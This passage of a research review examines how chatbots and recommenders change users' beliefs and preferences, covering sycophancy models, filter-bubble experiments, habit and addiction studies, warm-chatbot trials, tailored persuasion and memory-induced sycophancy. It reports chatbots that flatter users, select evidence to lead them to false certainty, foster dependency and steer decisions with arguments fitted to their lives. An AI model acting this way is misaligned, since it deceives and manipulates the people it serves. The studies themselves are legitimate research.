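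Combining the two measures did not remove the problem either. A chatbot that selected true evidence misled the warned user more often than one that invented evidence. Chandra and colleagues suggest that selection is harder to detect statistically. A chatbot that invents evidence can agree every time, whereas a truthful one sometimes has nothing agreeable to report and so looks more impartial.

The remaining risk is small. If a user has a correct model of the chatbot and starts out thinking a claim is as likely to be true as false, she can reach 99% confidence in a falsehood in at most about one conversation in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considers possible. Chandra and colleagues reply that even a small rate matters when a chatbot has many users, since 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

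Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, describe the same process with a continuous equation. The chatbot's agreement pushes a belief away from indecision with strength a, while the user's doubts pull it back. In the simplest case, where the user is equally ready to switch in either direction at rate r, the belief returns to the middle if a is less than 2r and settles at one extreme if a is greater. They suggest that users test a chatbot by starting several separate conversations, leaning slightly towards a different answer in each, and checking whether the evidence it gives shifts to favour that answer.

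These models prove that sycophancy can make even a user who reasons well certain of something false, but they don't measure how often this happens. The simulated user talks to no one else, never leaves and gives every message its full weight. Chandra and colleagues regard this user as an upper limit on how well real people could resist, but a stubborn person who ignores most of what a chatbot tells them would be safer. Real users may also do worse. Torres, for example, kept spiralling even after he came to suspect that his chatbot was flattering him. The model also leaves out other features of the reported cases, such as withdrawal from friends.

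### Advice that takes the user's side

Experiments on personal advice show that flattery can change how people see their own conduct. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments, with 2,405 participants in the United States. In the first two, 1,605 people imagined themselves as someone whose dispute had been posted on a Reddit forum. The forum's members had judged that person to be in the wrong, while OpenAI's GPT-4o had taken the person's side. Participants read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what the person had done. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns talking to a sycophantic or a critical chatbot about a real conflict from their past.

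On a seven-point scale, people who received the sycophantic replies rated themselves more "in the right", by 2.04 and 1.53 points in the imagined disputes and by 1.04 points in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or put things right, by 1.45, 1.03 and 0.49 points respectively. When they wrote to the other person, 50% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read criticism.

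Both parts of biased sampling appear in these results. The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, so they more often left out evidence that might have changed the user's mind. Participants often described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective" or "fair", and the effect was stronger among those who thought it more objective. Telling people that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less but did not reduce its influence on their judgment.

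Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with criticism and had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as mild approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people less sure of themselves. Nobody had established who was right in the real conflicts, so those results show that participants' conviction changed, not necessarily that they were mistaken. Participants also preferred the sycophantic chatbot, which gives developers who train on users' approval a reason to keep it sycophantic.

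### Filter bubbles in field experiments

People worried that recommenders would change users' beliefs long before they had the same worry about chatbots. In Burr and colleagues' political example of the feedback loop, a reader's beliefs adapt to the articles the recommender selects, and she then opens more extreme ones. The writer Eli Pariser popularised the name "filter bubble" for the result. Researchers have since run experiments that altered the recommendations thousands of people received, and most found little or no change in political attitudes.

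Liu, Hu and colleagues built a video site resembling YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people (*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, 2025). In three of the experiments, participants watched an opening video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose up to four more from YouTube's real recommendations. The balanced version of the site offered two videos from each side of the issue each time, while the slanted version offered three from the same side as the video just watched and one from the other. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average.

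The slanted version led liberals to choose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often, and conservatives to choose them 12 points less often. But it hardly affected their opinions. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), the experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04, and almost all the differences were indistinguishable from zero. Both exceptions came from one of the minimum-wage experiments, where conservatives moved 0.03 to the right, and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved 0.05.

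The fourth experiment tested the idea of a "rabbit hole" by showing people a fixed series of videos that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level. The escalation made no difference. Moderates' opinions did respond to which side the videos took, so the survey could detect persuasion. However, the recommendations in these experiments took no account of a viewer's history, so they tested a slanted supply of videos without an agent that learns about the viewer.

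Facebook's recommender learns about its users, and during the 2020 US election its owner, Meta, worked with academics to alter users' feeds. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that reduced how much content people saw from friends, pages and groups who shared their politics. For three months, this content fell from 53.7% to 36.2% of their feeds. Among 23,377 users, the reduction had no detectable effect on any of eight measures, including hostility to the other party, how extreme their views were and belief in false claims.

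Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. An effect of that size would move a person from the middle of a group of 100 to about 55th place. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) report in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* that removing political advertisements, reducing reshared posts or putting the feed in chronological order also had no effect on polarisation in other experiments on Facebook and Instagram.

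One explanation is that the changes were small compared with everything else people see and hear. For the median user, political posts and news each made up about 7% of the Facebook feed, and Facebook is only one of many sources. Only about a fifth of users got more than three quarters of their content from like-minded sources. Users also partly made up for the change by engaging more often with the like-minded posts that remained. Nyhan and colleagues add that removing like-minded content may not reverse the effects of earlier exposure.

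An experiment on X supports that last explanation. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, those who switched were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who were already using it.

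The algorithm promoted conservative posts and demoted those of traditional news organisations. It also led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts they kept seeing after leaving the algorithmic feed. An experiment that only turns an algorithm off, as the Meta experiment did, could therefore miss an effect that began when people first used the algorithm. These findings differ from the original filter bubble claim, because opinions moved in one direction overall and hostility between the parties did not change. The result comes from about 1,200 people who had been using the chronological feed although the algorithmic one was the default, and others might respond differently.

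Experiments that targeted hostile or divisive posts have shifted people's feelings about the other political party. In one, described by Stray and colleagues, Piccardi and others moved such posts down people's X feeds for ten days, which warmed those feelings by 2.1 degrees on a 100-point "thermometer". A researcher who co-wrote an earlier study of echo chambers told Science Media Centre Spain that this result helps reconcile the mixed evidence, since changing only the ideological mix of a feed often has little effect.

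Most of these surveys measure attitudes, which, like preferences, depend on both beliefs and values. Nyhan and colleagues measured belief in false claims, which is closer to a pure test of belief, and found no change.

### Whether the exposure was too short

People use these systems for years, while the experiments last for minutes or months, so defenders of the filter-bubble claim can argue that the experiments miss long-term effects. Liu and colleagues accept that they can't rule out such effects. But they also reviewed a decade of persuasion experiments in *PNAS*, the journal that published theirs, and found a median exposure of 101 seconds. Many of those experiments changed people's opinions, so a 23-minute session is long enough for ordinary persuasion. The defenders' argument therefore depends on effects that are too small to detect at first and then accumulate.

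Whether these effects accumulate depends on how fast they fade. Suppose a feed moves someone's attitudes by 0.005 s.d. a month. If nothing fades, the total after three months is 0.015 s.d., which is below the 0.019 s.d. that the Facebook experiment could detect for hostility between the parties. After ten years it is 0.6 s.d., a large change. If half of the accumulated effect fades each month, the total never exceeds 0.01 s.d. The null results are compatible with both cases.

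The longest of these experiments found no sign that the effect grew over time. Stray and colleagues used a browser extension to rerank the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of 9,386 people for six months, during and after the 2024 US election. They tried five rankings, with changes such as promoting constructive posts or adding reliable news. Together these reduced hostility between the parties by about 0.03 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties by 1.5 degrees. That is no more than Piccardi and others achieved in ten days, although the rankings were different and the extension could not change what people saw on their phones. News knowledge did not improve. Nyhan and colleagues found that the effect of their change on Facebook did not depend on how long a person had been a member.

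The experiment on X gives the reply some support, because it identified a way for early exposure to have lasting effects. The researchers also suggest, in a University of St.Gallen summary, that party loyalty may take much longer to shift than opinions about current events. To establish the reply, a study would need to assign new users to different feeds at random, before any recommender had learned about them, and survey them repeatedly for years. The differences between the groups would have to grow with exposure, and some of the change would have to remain after everyone had switched to the same feed.

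*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* points out that a ranking algorithm can also change what people write, by rewarding some kinds of post with a larger audience. An experiment that alters a few thousand feeds leaves those rewards unchanged, so both groups read posts written for the old algorithm. Detecting this effect would require changing the ranking for whole communities at once.

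## Changes in what users want

Someone who likes a political party more after months with a new feed has undergone a utility change if they have come to care more about what the party stands for, but not if they have only learned something about its policies.

### A test for a change in utility

To test for a change in utility, researchers can hold a person's information fixed and see whether their ranking of options still changes. They could tell the viewer from the earlier example that a documentary has a 50% chance of being absorbing and a comedy clip has a 90% chance of being funny. If she picks the documentary now and the comedy some months later, and accepts the stated odds both times, a change in her beliefs about those odds can't explain the switch. By using odds, researchers can also detect a change that they would miss if the outcomes were certain. Suppose the value she puts on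 an absorbing documentary falls from 10 to 6, while the value she puts on a funny clip stays at 4. She would switch to the clip at the stated odds, but she would choose the documentary both times if it were certain to be absorbing and the clip were certain to be funny.

A passing state can produce the same switch. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that hunger and arousal alter what people find desirable. The timing of rewards can also produce it. People often plan to wait for the better of two rewards while both are far off, then take the lesser one when it becomes available. To exclude such cases, researchers would need to repeat the test in similar conditions, some time after the exposure has ended. They would also need a comparison group that answers the same questions, because asking people what they prefer can shape their preferences.

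Learning about oneself is harder to rule out. A listener who enjoys opera after ten recordings may have acquired a taste for it or discovered one she already had. Testing people on things they know well reduces this problem, because someone who has watched football for twenty years has little left to learn about whether she likes it.

Kanwal and Tran add that people have several layers of preference at once, from momentary urges to long-term commitments and values. A player may come to crave a game's daily reward and still think sleep matters more, a conflict that a single number for utility doesn't show.

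### How a taste could change

Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, turned three effects from psychology into rules for simulated users of a recommender. They represent a user's tastes as a list of numbers, w, and each item as a matching list, v. An item gets a high rating when the two lists point in the same direction. Each rule changes w after a recommendation, at a speed c between 0 and 1.

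Mere exposure is the tendency to like things more as they become familiar. In one experiment that Curmei and colleagues cite, people repeatedly saw pictures of invented products with different proportions. Each exposure raised their rating of a shape by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, but by only 0.03 when the presentation drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was. The rule is:

w(next) = w + c(v − w)

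Suppose a user's taste for sport is −0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the agent shows her only sport (v = 1). If c is 0.1, each video closes a tenth of the remaining gap between her taste and v. Her taste rises above zero with the fourth video and reaches 0.48 after ten. The moving taste in the earlier worked example followed the same rule, with c = 0.05. Under this rule, she comes to like sport more even if she dislikes every video. Much of the evidence does not go that far, because many exposure experiments used meaningless stimuli, such as Japanese characters shown to people who could not read them.

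Under reinforcement, people come to prefer whatever turns out better than they expected. The change depends on the surprise, z, which is the latest rating minus a weighted average of earlier ones, scaled so that extreme surprises have a limited effect:

w(next) = w + c|z|(sign(z)v − w)

A pleasant surprise moves the user's taste towards the item, and a disappointment moves it towards the item's opposite, −v. (The paper's printed formula reverses the subtraction, which contradicts the text by turning disappointments into pleasant surprises.) In simulations with a recommender that always picked the top-scoring item, interest rose and collapsed in cycles. The user's expectations caught up with her enjoyment, one slightly dull video started a decline, and she lost interest until another topic surprised her. Curmei and colleagues know of no such cycles in the psychological literature, so this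 version of the rule may be wrong.

Burr and colleagues emphasize unpredictable rewards. Pulling down a feed to refresh it may or may not reveal a new notification, which they compare to gambling. Dopamine signals track the difference between expected and actual reward, so a reward that never varies soon stops producing a signal. But the reinforcement rule above does not explain why people would become hooked. If good and bad surprises are equally large and frequent, the pushes towards and away from the item cancel out, and the rest of the rule shrinks the taste towards zero. An explanation of compulsive refreshing has to show how the urge can grow when the average rating does not.

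Habit formation means that using something now makes a person want to use it more later. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), in *Digital Addiction*, model a habit as a stock, h, that past use builds up:

h(next) = ρ(h + x)

Here x is the amount of use in the current period, and ρ, which is between 0 and 1, sets how much of the stock carries over to the next. A further minute of use is worth more to the user when the stock is larger. With ρ = 0.5, for example, a person who uses an app for two hours every period has a steady stock of 2. If she cuts down to one hour for one period, the stock falls to 1.5, and she is less tempted to use the app in the next. This rule depends on what she does, unlike the exposure rule, which depends on what she sees.

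Hedonic adaptation works against lasting change, because enjoyment drifts back to a baseline, b:

w(next) = w + c(b − w)

Students who had picked a sticker and put it on an everyday object were 4.5 points less happy with it, out of 100, three days later. Listeners' enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points between the ten-second and one-minute marks. If the reluctant sports viewer's taste also drifts back towards its baseline of −0.5, covering 1% of the remaining distance at each step, endless sport takes it to 0.86 instead of 1. If the exposure then stopped, her taste would need 69 steps to get halfway back to the baseline.

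Under all three of Curmei and colleagues' rules, tastes stay within limits, unlike in the model by Jiang and colleagues, where interest can grow forever. Curmei and colleagues did not fit their rules to data from a real recommender, so we can't tell from their work how fast each process runs or which one dominates. Choosing can also change tastes. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that people often value an option more after picking it, mainly when their initial preference was weak. So when a user likes two options almost equally, an agent that gets a click on one may help make the user prefer it.

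### "Wanting" and liking

A person may keep seeking something they enjoy less than they used to. The best-developed account of this comes from research on drugs. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, separate liking, the pleasure of a reward, from "wanting", a motivational pull that depends on dopamine and is often triggered by cues. The quotation marks distinguish it from ordinary wanting, which *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* describes as a conscious desire with a goal. Someone who opens an app to find a friend's address wants something in the ordinary sense, while someone who opens it for no particular reason after seeing the red badge on its icon may only be "wanting".

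Robinson and Berridge's evidence began with rats that had lost 98% to 99% of the dopamine in the relevant brain areas. These rats never ate or drank voluntarily, but their faces still showed the usual signs of pleasure when experimenters put a sweet solution in their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food harder without any sign that they liked it more. In people, drugs that suppress dopamine reduce wanting but not liking. In one experiment, cocaine users with two buttons kept pressing the one that delivered a dose too small to feel, while insisting that they had pressed both equally and that both delivered a placebo.

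According to the theory, repeated drug use makes the dopamine systems of vulnerable people more sensitive to drug cues, sometimes for years. Their "wanting" then grows while their liking stays the same or falls. Most people who try a drug don't become addicted, and even with heroin, only 25% to 40% do.

If a feed or a chatbot had a similar effect, an agent that learned from behaviour would mistake more frequent use for higher utility, even if the user enjoyed each visit less and did not value the visits more on reflection.

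### A month with warmer and colder chatbots

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that tested whether how much people like a chatbot can differ from how much they want to use it. A sample of 2,028 adults, matched to the UK population on age, gender and race, talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered a survey a month later.

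Kirk and colleagues controlled the chatbot's warmth with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal activations to push its replies towards a trait. They used Meta's Llama-3.1-70B and multiplied the vector by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. With positive multipliers, the chatbot joked, claimed emotions and life experiences, and expressed interest in building a relationship. With negative ones, it was formal and distant. Unlike a written instruction, the vector kept working when a user asked the chatbot to change its manner. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either their emotional lives or UK politics, and varied whether the chatbot remembered past conversations. Memory had little effect on most outcomes.

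The table compares the two positive doses ("warm") with the two negative ones ("cold") on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Average advantage of warm models | Course over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | 7.4 points | Advantage fell from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | 0.2 points (not significant) | No clear change |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6.0 points | Rose in all groups, faster with warm models |
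| Feeling connected and understood | 10.3 points | Fell in all groups, faster with warm models |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | 5.8 points | Asked only before and after the month |

The gap in engagement between warm and cold chatbots narrowed, as people found warm ones slightly less engaging with each session and cold ones slightly more. Yet people who had used warm chatbots were sadder when the conversations ended and more inclined to seek AI companionship in the future. Among people who had only one session, warmth had no detectable effect on that inclination a month later.

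Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a warmth dose of 0.5, and people liked the warmest chatbot less. The trial tested only five doses, so the true peak could be above or below 0.5. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 language models released from 2023 to 2025 on the same scale, and the median 2025 model corresponded to a dose of 0.28.

Warm chatbots did not improve users' emotional or social health. The difference between warm and cold models was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health and 0.04 for social health, and the results rule out benefits larger than about 0.05 and 0.10 respectively. People felt a little better right after talking to a warm chatbot, but this effect shrank over the weeks. Those who discussed their emotional lives ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.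 Compared with the single-session group, those who discussed their emotional lives were no worse off, while those who discussed politics were better off. This suggests that the first group missed a benefit more than it was harmed, although the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two studies.

Kirk and colleagues interpret the results as showing that liking and wanting diverged. They measured wanting by sadness at the end of the week, which differs somewhat from an urge triggered by a cue. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. To check behaviour, the researchers let participants either say goodbye to the chatbot or leave at once. Overall, 44% said goodbye, and the odds were twice as high as after a single session, but on average participants said goodbye to warm models no more often than to cold ones.

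The researchers also sorted participants by whether their own liking and sadness had risen or fallen. Sadness rose while liking fell for 23%, a pattern the researchers call a signal of dependency. That is less than the 28% or so expected by chance if the two had moved independently, since liking fell for 41% of participants overall and sadness rose for 68%. The randomised comparison is more informative. For every 23 people who got a warm model instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern. The difference was one in 11 between people who discussed emotional topics with a warm model and those who discussed politics with a cold one.

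The growing wish for companionship was a change in preference, but the trial can't show that it was a change in utility, because participants also gained information about what talking to such a chatbot is like. Those with warm models also became more likely to believe that AI systems are conscious, by 4.9 points, and someone who believes that may expect more from an AI friend. The vector also made the model more sycophantic, so part of the effect may have come from agreement rather than warmth. Because the trial compared warm models with cold ones, the difference could also come from cold chatbots putting people off companionship, rather than warm ones attracting them.

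### Habit and temptation on the phone

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song studied the same question through phone use. Between March and July 2020, they recorded the screen time of about 2,000 American adults with Android phones, focusing on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Their experiment had two treatments, which they assigned independently.

To measure habit, a quarter of participants were offered $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. During those weeks, they used the apps 56 minutes a day less than the control group, a drop of 39%. After the payments stopped, they still used them 19 minutes a day less over the next three weeks and 12 minutes a day less over the three weeks after that.

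This comes closer to meeting the test for a utility change, because participants learned nothing new about the apps from the payments and the difference persisted after the incentive ended. They may still have learned something by abstaining, such as how little they missed Facebook.

The participants predicted the lasting drop quite accurately but hardly acted on their prediction. They knew about the payments three weeks ahead, and cutting down early would have weakened the habit and made the money easier to earn. Their early reduction was only 12% of what Allcott and colleagues would expect from people who took full account of their habits.

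The other treatment measured self-control. Participants could set a daily limit for each app. Changes to the limits took effect the next day, and most participants could not override a limit immediately. They were not paid to set limits, but 78% set ones that constrained their use and kept them to the end. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. Participants were willing to give up $4.20 on average to keep the feature for three weeks, which people content with their phone use would have had no reason to do.

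The economists' model explains this with a temptation term. When people plan ahead, they value an amount of use, x, at u(x), but when the moment arrives, they choose as if it were worth u(x) + γx. The extra γx leads them to use the app more than they would have chosen in advance, and that use adds to the habit stock, which raises later use. Removing temptation would therefore reduce use by more than the 22 minutes a day that the limits cut directly. The model's long-run estimate is a reduction of 48 minutes a day, or 31% of use.

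The 31% estimate relies on several assumptions, including that habits fade at a constant rate and that the limits removed temptation completely. If the limits removed only part of it, the true share would be higher. The participants had volunteered, the pandemic had just begun, and the surveys guided people through setting limits, which probably increased the effect. Reweighting the sample to resemble the US population raised the estimate.

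People also varied widely around this average. According to *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief based on the same experiment, self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

The 31% figure does not measure how much the apps changed what people value. In the model, temptation is a fixed gap between what people plan and what they do, and only the habit stock changes with use. The experiment also didn't change the apps' recommendations, so it doesn't show how much of the habit or temptation came from an agent adapting to its user.

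### Whether "addiction" is the right word

In 2018, Burr and colleagues presented behavioural addiction as a possible second-order effect. An agent learns which content rewards a user, the user returns for more, and the agent gets better at rewarding them with each visit. They noted that a former president of Facebook had described the site as "a social validation feedback loop" that exploited a weakness in human psychology, and that the World Health Organization was about to recognise gaming disorder. But they wrote that the evidence was not enough to settle the matter. One study that reported signs of addiction to Facebook had surveyed only college students and adapted its criteria from those for substance dependence.

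The evidence has improved since then, but researchers still mean different things by "addiction". Allcott and colleagues call a product addictive if it combines habit formation with self-control problems, and their experiment found both. Clinicians look for a cluster of symptoms, such as cravings, withdrawal and continued use despite harm. The main American manual of mental disorders, the DSM-5, includes gambling disorder but not social media addiction.

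*Overestimates of social media addiction are common but costly* (Anderson and Wood, 2025) compared 1,204 American adults' own views of their Instagram use with clinical indicators. Far more of them thought they were addicted than showed the symptoms. *A cross-sectional study on social media addiction* (2026) gave 720 young students in Madhya Pradesh, India, a questionnaire with a cut-off score. The share of people these studies count as addicted depends heavily on the measure.

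| What the researchers counted | People studied | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms consistent with possible addiction | US Instagram users | About 2% |
| Agreeing at least partly that one is addicted | US Instagram users | 18% |
| A score of 24 or more on the Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale | Students in Madhya Pradesh | 18.3% |
| At least one sign of severe addiction "often" or "always" | Participants in the phone experiment | 41% |

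Anderson and Wood conclude that most excessive social media use is a habit. Calling it an addiction may do harm, Science Media Centre Spain reports, because people who believe they are addicted may find it harder to control their use and feel guiltier about it. Anderson and Wood found 4,383 American news articles over three years that used the phrase "social media addiction" and 50 that used "social media habit".

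In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google had designed their platforms negligently and awarded $6 million in damages, according to a policy brief by Allcott and colleagues. The verdict concerned the companies' conduct in a single case and does not establish how many users are addicted.

Some heavy users may simply enjoy what they are doing. *When time slows down* (2025) points out that two people who spend equally long on social networks may differ in whether their use is a problem, so hours alone can't identify addiction. In the phone experiment, about 42% of participants didn't want to change how long they used their phones, and only 19% thought their phones made their lives worse. A habit can also be welcome. In the economist's model of "rational" addiction, which leaves out temptation, people foresee the habits they are forming and choose them anyway, as someone who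 takes up running might.

Enjoyment can't explain all of the use, however, since people who enjoyed every minute would not pay to be locked out. Even with self-control problems, users get value from the apps. Allcott and colleagues estimate that these problems cost American social media users about $20 billion a year in total, while individual platforms give them benefits worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion.

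One suggestion is to judge particular features by what users would choose in advance. Autoplay is addictive in the economists' sense if people would switch it off for next week but keep watching whenever it is on, and merely engaging if they would choose to keep it. Both kinds of feature increase the time people spend, and the phone experiment could not separate them because it measured each app as a whole.

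## Whether personalisation itself causes the change

People may change over a month of using an agent. The agent's growing model of them could be the cause, but repeated use can change people even without personalisation. For example, a viewer may grow fond of a newsreader who knows nothing about her, and a game that gives every player the same daily reward can become a habit.

Researchers can test how much personalisation contributes to the change by randomly giving some people an agent that knows about them and others the same agent without that knowledge. If both groups change equally, the agent's knowledge isn't responsible. To show that repeated use is responsible, they would also need a group that doesn't use the agent.

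### Five days of relationship advice

*Tailored to you* reports a trial of the first kind by researchers at Google DeepMind. For 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships. Each day had a set topic, such as personal boundaries or planning a difficult conversation. One group's chatbot had no memory of earlier sessions. The second group's received a summary of the person's earlier conversations. The third group's had a profile of the person from the start, written by a language model from their answers to a long survey about their life, personality and values.

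Participants rated the chatbots with memory and with survey profiles as more personalised than the control, by 0.80 and 0.94 points respectively on a seven-point scale, but did not feel closer to them. After each session, they reported closeness by choosing one of seven pictures showing different degrees of overlap between themselves and the chatbot. Over the five days, closeness averaged 4.16 without personalisation, 4.18 with memory and 4.22 with the survey profile. It rose by about 0.15 points a session, with no detectable difference between the groups, although the margin of error means memory could have added up to about 0.09 points a session.

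The researchers preregistered some outcomes, meaning that before they collected the data, they committed to testing them. The other outcomes are exploratory, so a significant result on one of those is more likely to be a fluke.

| Outcome | Preregistered? | Memory, compared with no personalisation | Survey profile, compared with no personalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness | Yes | No detectable difference | No detectable difference |
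| Impossible suggestions accepted from an AI | Yes | No detectable difference | No detectable difference |
| How intimate or deep the conversation felt | Yes | No detectable difference | No detectable difference |
| Regret about sharing information | Yes | No detectable difference | No detectable difference |
| Comfort asking a human expert for advice | Yes | No detectable difference | Higher |
| Willingness to act on the chatbot's advice, first day | No | 0.34 points lower | 0.39 points lower |
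| Personal disclosures counted in the chat logs | No | Rose faster | No detectable difference on average |

For the second outcome, participants listed uses for a paperclip and could copy suggestions from an AI assistant. Ten suggestions were plausible and ten were impossible, such as slicing loaves of bread. The memory group accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than the control group did. Its members accepted, on average, about 0.5 more of the plausible ones, but this result was exploratory.

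The only significant preregistered difference between the groups concerned human advisers. After five days, people in the control and memory groups were less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for personal advice than before. The survey group showed no such drop for friends or experts, although only the result for experts was statistically significant. The paper reports that advantage as 0.30 points out of seven, but this figure is relative to the group's comfort with chatbots. The gap in comfort with experts themselves is about 0.23. The researchers had planned to analyse each kind of adviser separately but combined them instead. They suggest that a chatbot working from a prepared file seems more like a machine and so is less likely to replace a person. If so, this kind of personalisation prevented a change that otherwise came with using the chatbot.

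The lower willingness to act on advice also contradicts the usual worry. Willingness rose over the week in every group, but faster in the survey group, whose gap with the control group roughly halved. On the first day, the memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember and differed from the control only in its system prompt, which contained instructions on how to personalise, so those instructions probably caused the gap.

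The researchers measured disclosure by having a language model count statements about the user's feelings, opinions, experiences and circumstances. The count rose by about 0.16 per session in the control group and by a further 0.10 per session in the group whose agent had memory, although the two groups did not differ in how intimate they thought their conversations were. If this result holds up, an agent with memory learns about its user faster partly because the user tells it more.

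### Memory and persuasion in larger trials

In Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial of warm and cold chatbots, participants could easily tell whether their chatbot remembered past conversations, rating its memory at 83.6 out of 100 when it did and 33.0 when it did not. Yet memory had no detectable effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful they found the chatbot, or on their emotional or social health. Memory moved their view of the chatbot from tool towards friend by 3.0 points out of 100, compared with 14.5 for warmth, and increased their impression that AI is conscious by 4.5 points, compared with 11.0.

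Even people whose chatbot had no memory found it 13.2 points more personalised when it was warm. A friendly manner can evidently make users feel known by an agent that has stored nothing about them, so their reports of feeling known are poor evidence of what an agent's memory does.

An agent might still use what it knows about a user to change their mind. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, through three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Language models argued for an assigned position on a political issue, and participants rated their agreement with that position before and after the conversation. Some models received the participant's initial rating and the reasons for it. For others, the researchers used personal data, including age, gender and party, to train the model or a second system that selected its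 replies.

Personalisation added 0.43 points on a 100-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no single method added more than 1 point. Models simply told to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.34 points, and telling them to concentrate on facts and evidence added another 2.29. Even the models without personal data could respond to what participants wrote during the conversation, so the experiments measured the benefit of having that data in advance. A model that learns nothing about its listener might do worse than either kind of model tested.

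### The same argument, fitted to a person's life

Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, found a larger effect on decisions in a preregistered experiment with 240 American investors. Each participant ranked three anonymous drug companies as long-term investments, discussed them with an AI and ranked them again. The researchers chose companies that were about equally attractive and assigned the AI one of the six possible rankings to defend, regardless of what the participant thought.

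For half of the participants, the AI connected every reply to their circumstances, such as their job, age, income or household. For half of all participants, chosen independently of the first grouping, it matched its way of speaking to their personality. The company facts and the order of the argument stayed the same throughout.

When the AI referred to their circumstances, 59.2% of participants changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% when it did not, and their new rankings were closer to the AI's. Matching their personality had no reliable effect. Participants did not rate the tailored AI as detectably more correct, intelligent, likeable or trustworthy. Nor did they rate its replies as better or feel more willing to return to it. They did report feeling more influenced (5.20 compared with 4.46 on a seven-point scale), but noticing the influence evidently did not cancel it.

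A tailored argument can improve a decision. Someone close to retirement, for example, may have good reason to prefer a steadier company. But here the AI used people's circumstances to support whichever ranking it was given, so its success doesn't show that the ranking suited them.

Participants also rated how likely they were to invest in each company, from 0 to 100, and these ratings limit what can be concluded from the rankings. The gap between the AI's first and last choices widened in the AI's favour by 27.6 points with tailoring and 27.4 without it. The experiment found no sign that tailoring changed the ratings, though it could have missed a difference of up to about 10 points. Because the three companies were similar, a small consideration may be enough to reverse their order.

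### Whether memory makes assistants more agreeable

Storing memories about a user might also influence that user indirectly, by making the assistant more likely to agree with them. *PersistBench* (2026) uses the term "memory-induced sycophancy" for cases where stored facts about a user's beliefs or identity sway an answer that should not depend on them. In *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), adding a mistaken memory from the user before a factual question made all three models tested less accurate and more sycophantic.

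In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) examined how this happens by simulating conversations in which a user expressed a misconception. They then asked a model a question on the same subject, giving it either the full conversation or notes that a commercial memory system had extracted from it. They counted how often the model switched to the user's mistaken answer on questions it had answered correctly without any context.

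| What GPT-5.2 saw | Switched on moral questions | Switched on science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 5.7% | 1.1% |
| Notes from Zep | 18.1% | 3.7% |
| Notes from MemOS | 34.3% | 2.6% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 41.2% | 3.5% |

The notes usually recorded what the user believed but left out the assistant's objections. With Mem0, models switched answers on about 42% of moral questions even when the assistant had challenged the misconception in the earlier conversation. The rate fell to 6.9% when the user had accepted the correction, because the notes did include the user's retraction. Memory made the models defer to users who were right as well as those who were wrong. When the user had been right and the model wrong, the notes led the model to the correct answer on 72% to 87% of moral questions.

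Real conversation histories can have a similar effect. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of chatbot conversations from 38 American students. They asked five models for advice about ten conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. Without context, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to suggest any fault in 30% of its replies. Adding a memory profile of the student raised this by 45 percentage points. The increase was 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini, but GPT-5.1 showed no significant change, so memory does not always make a model more agreeable.

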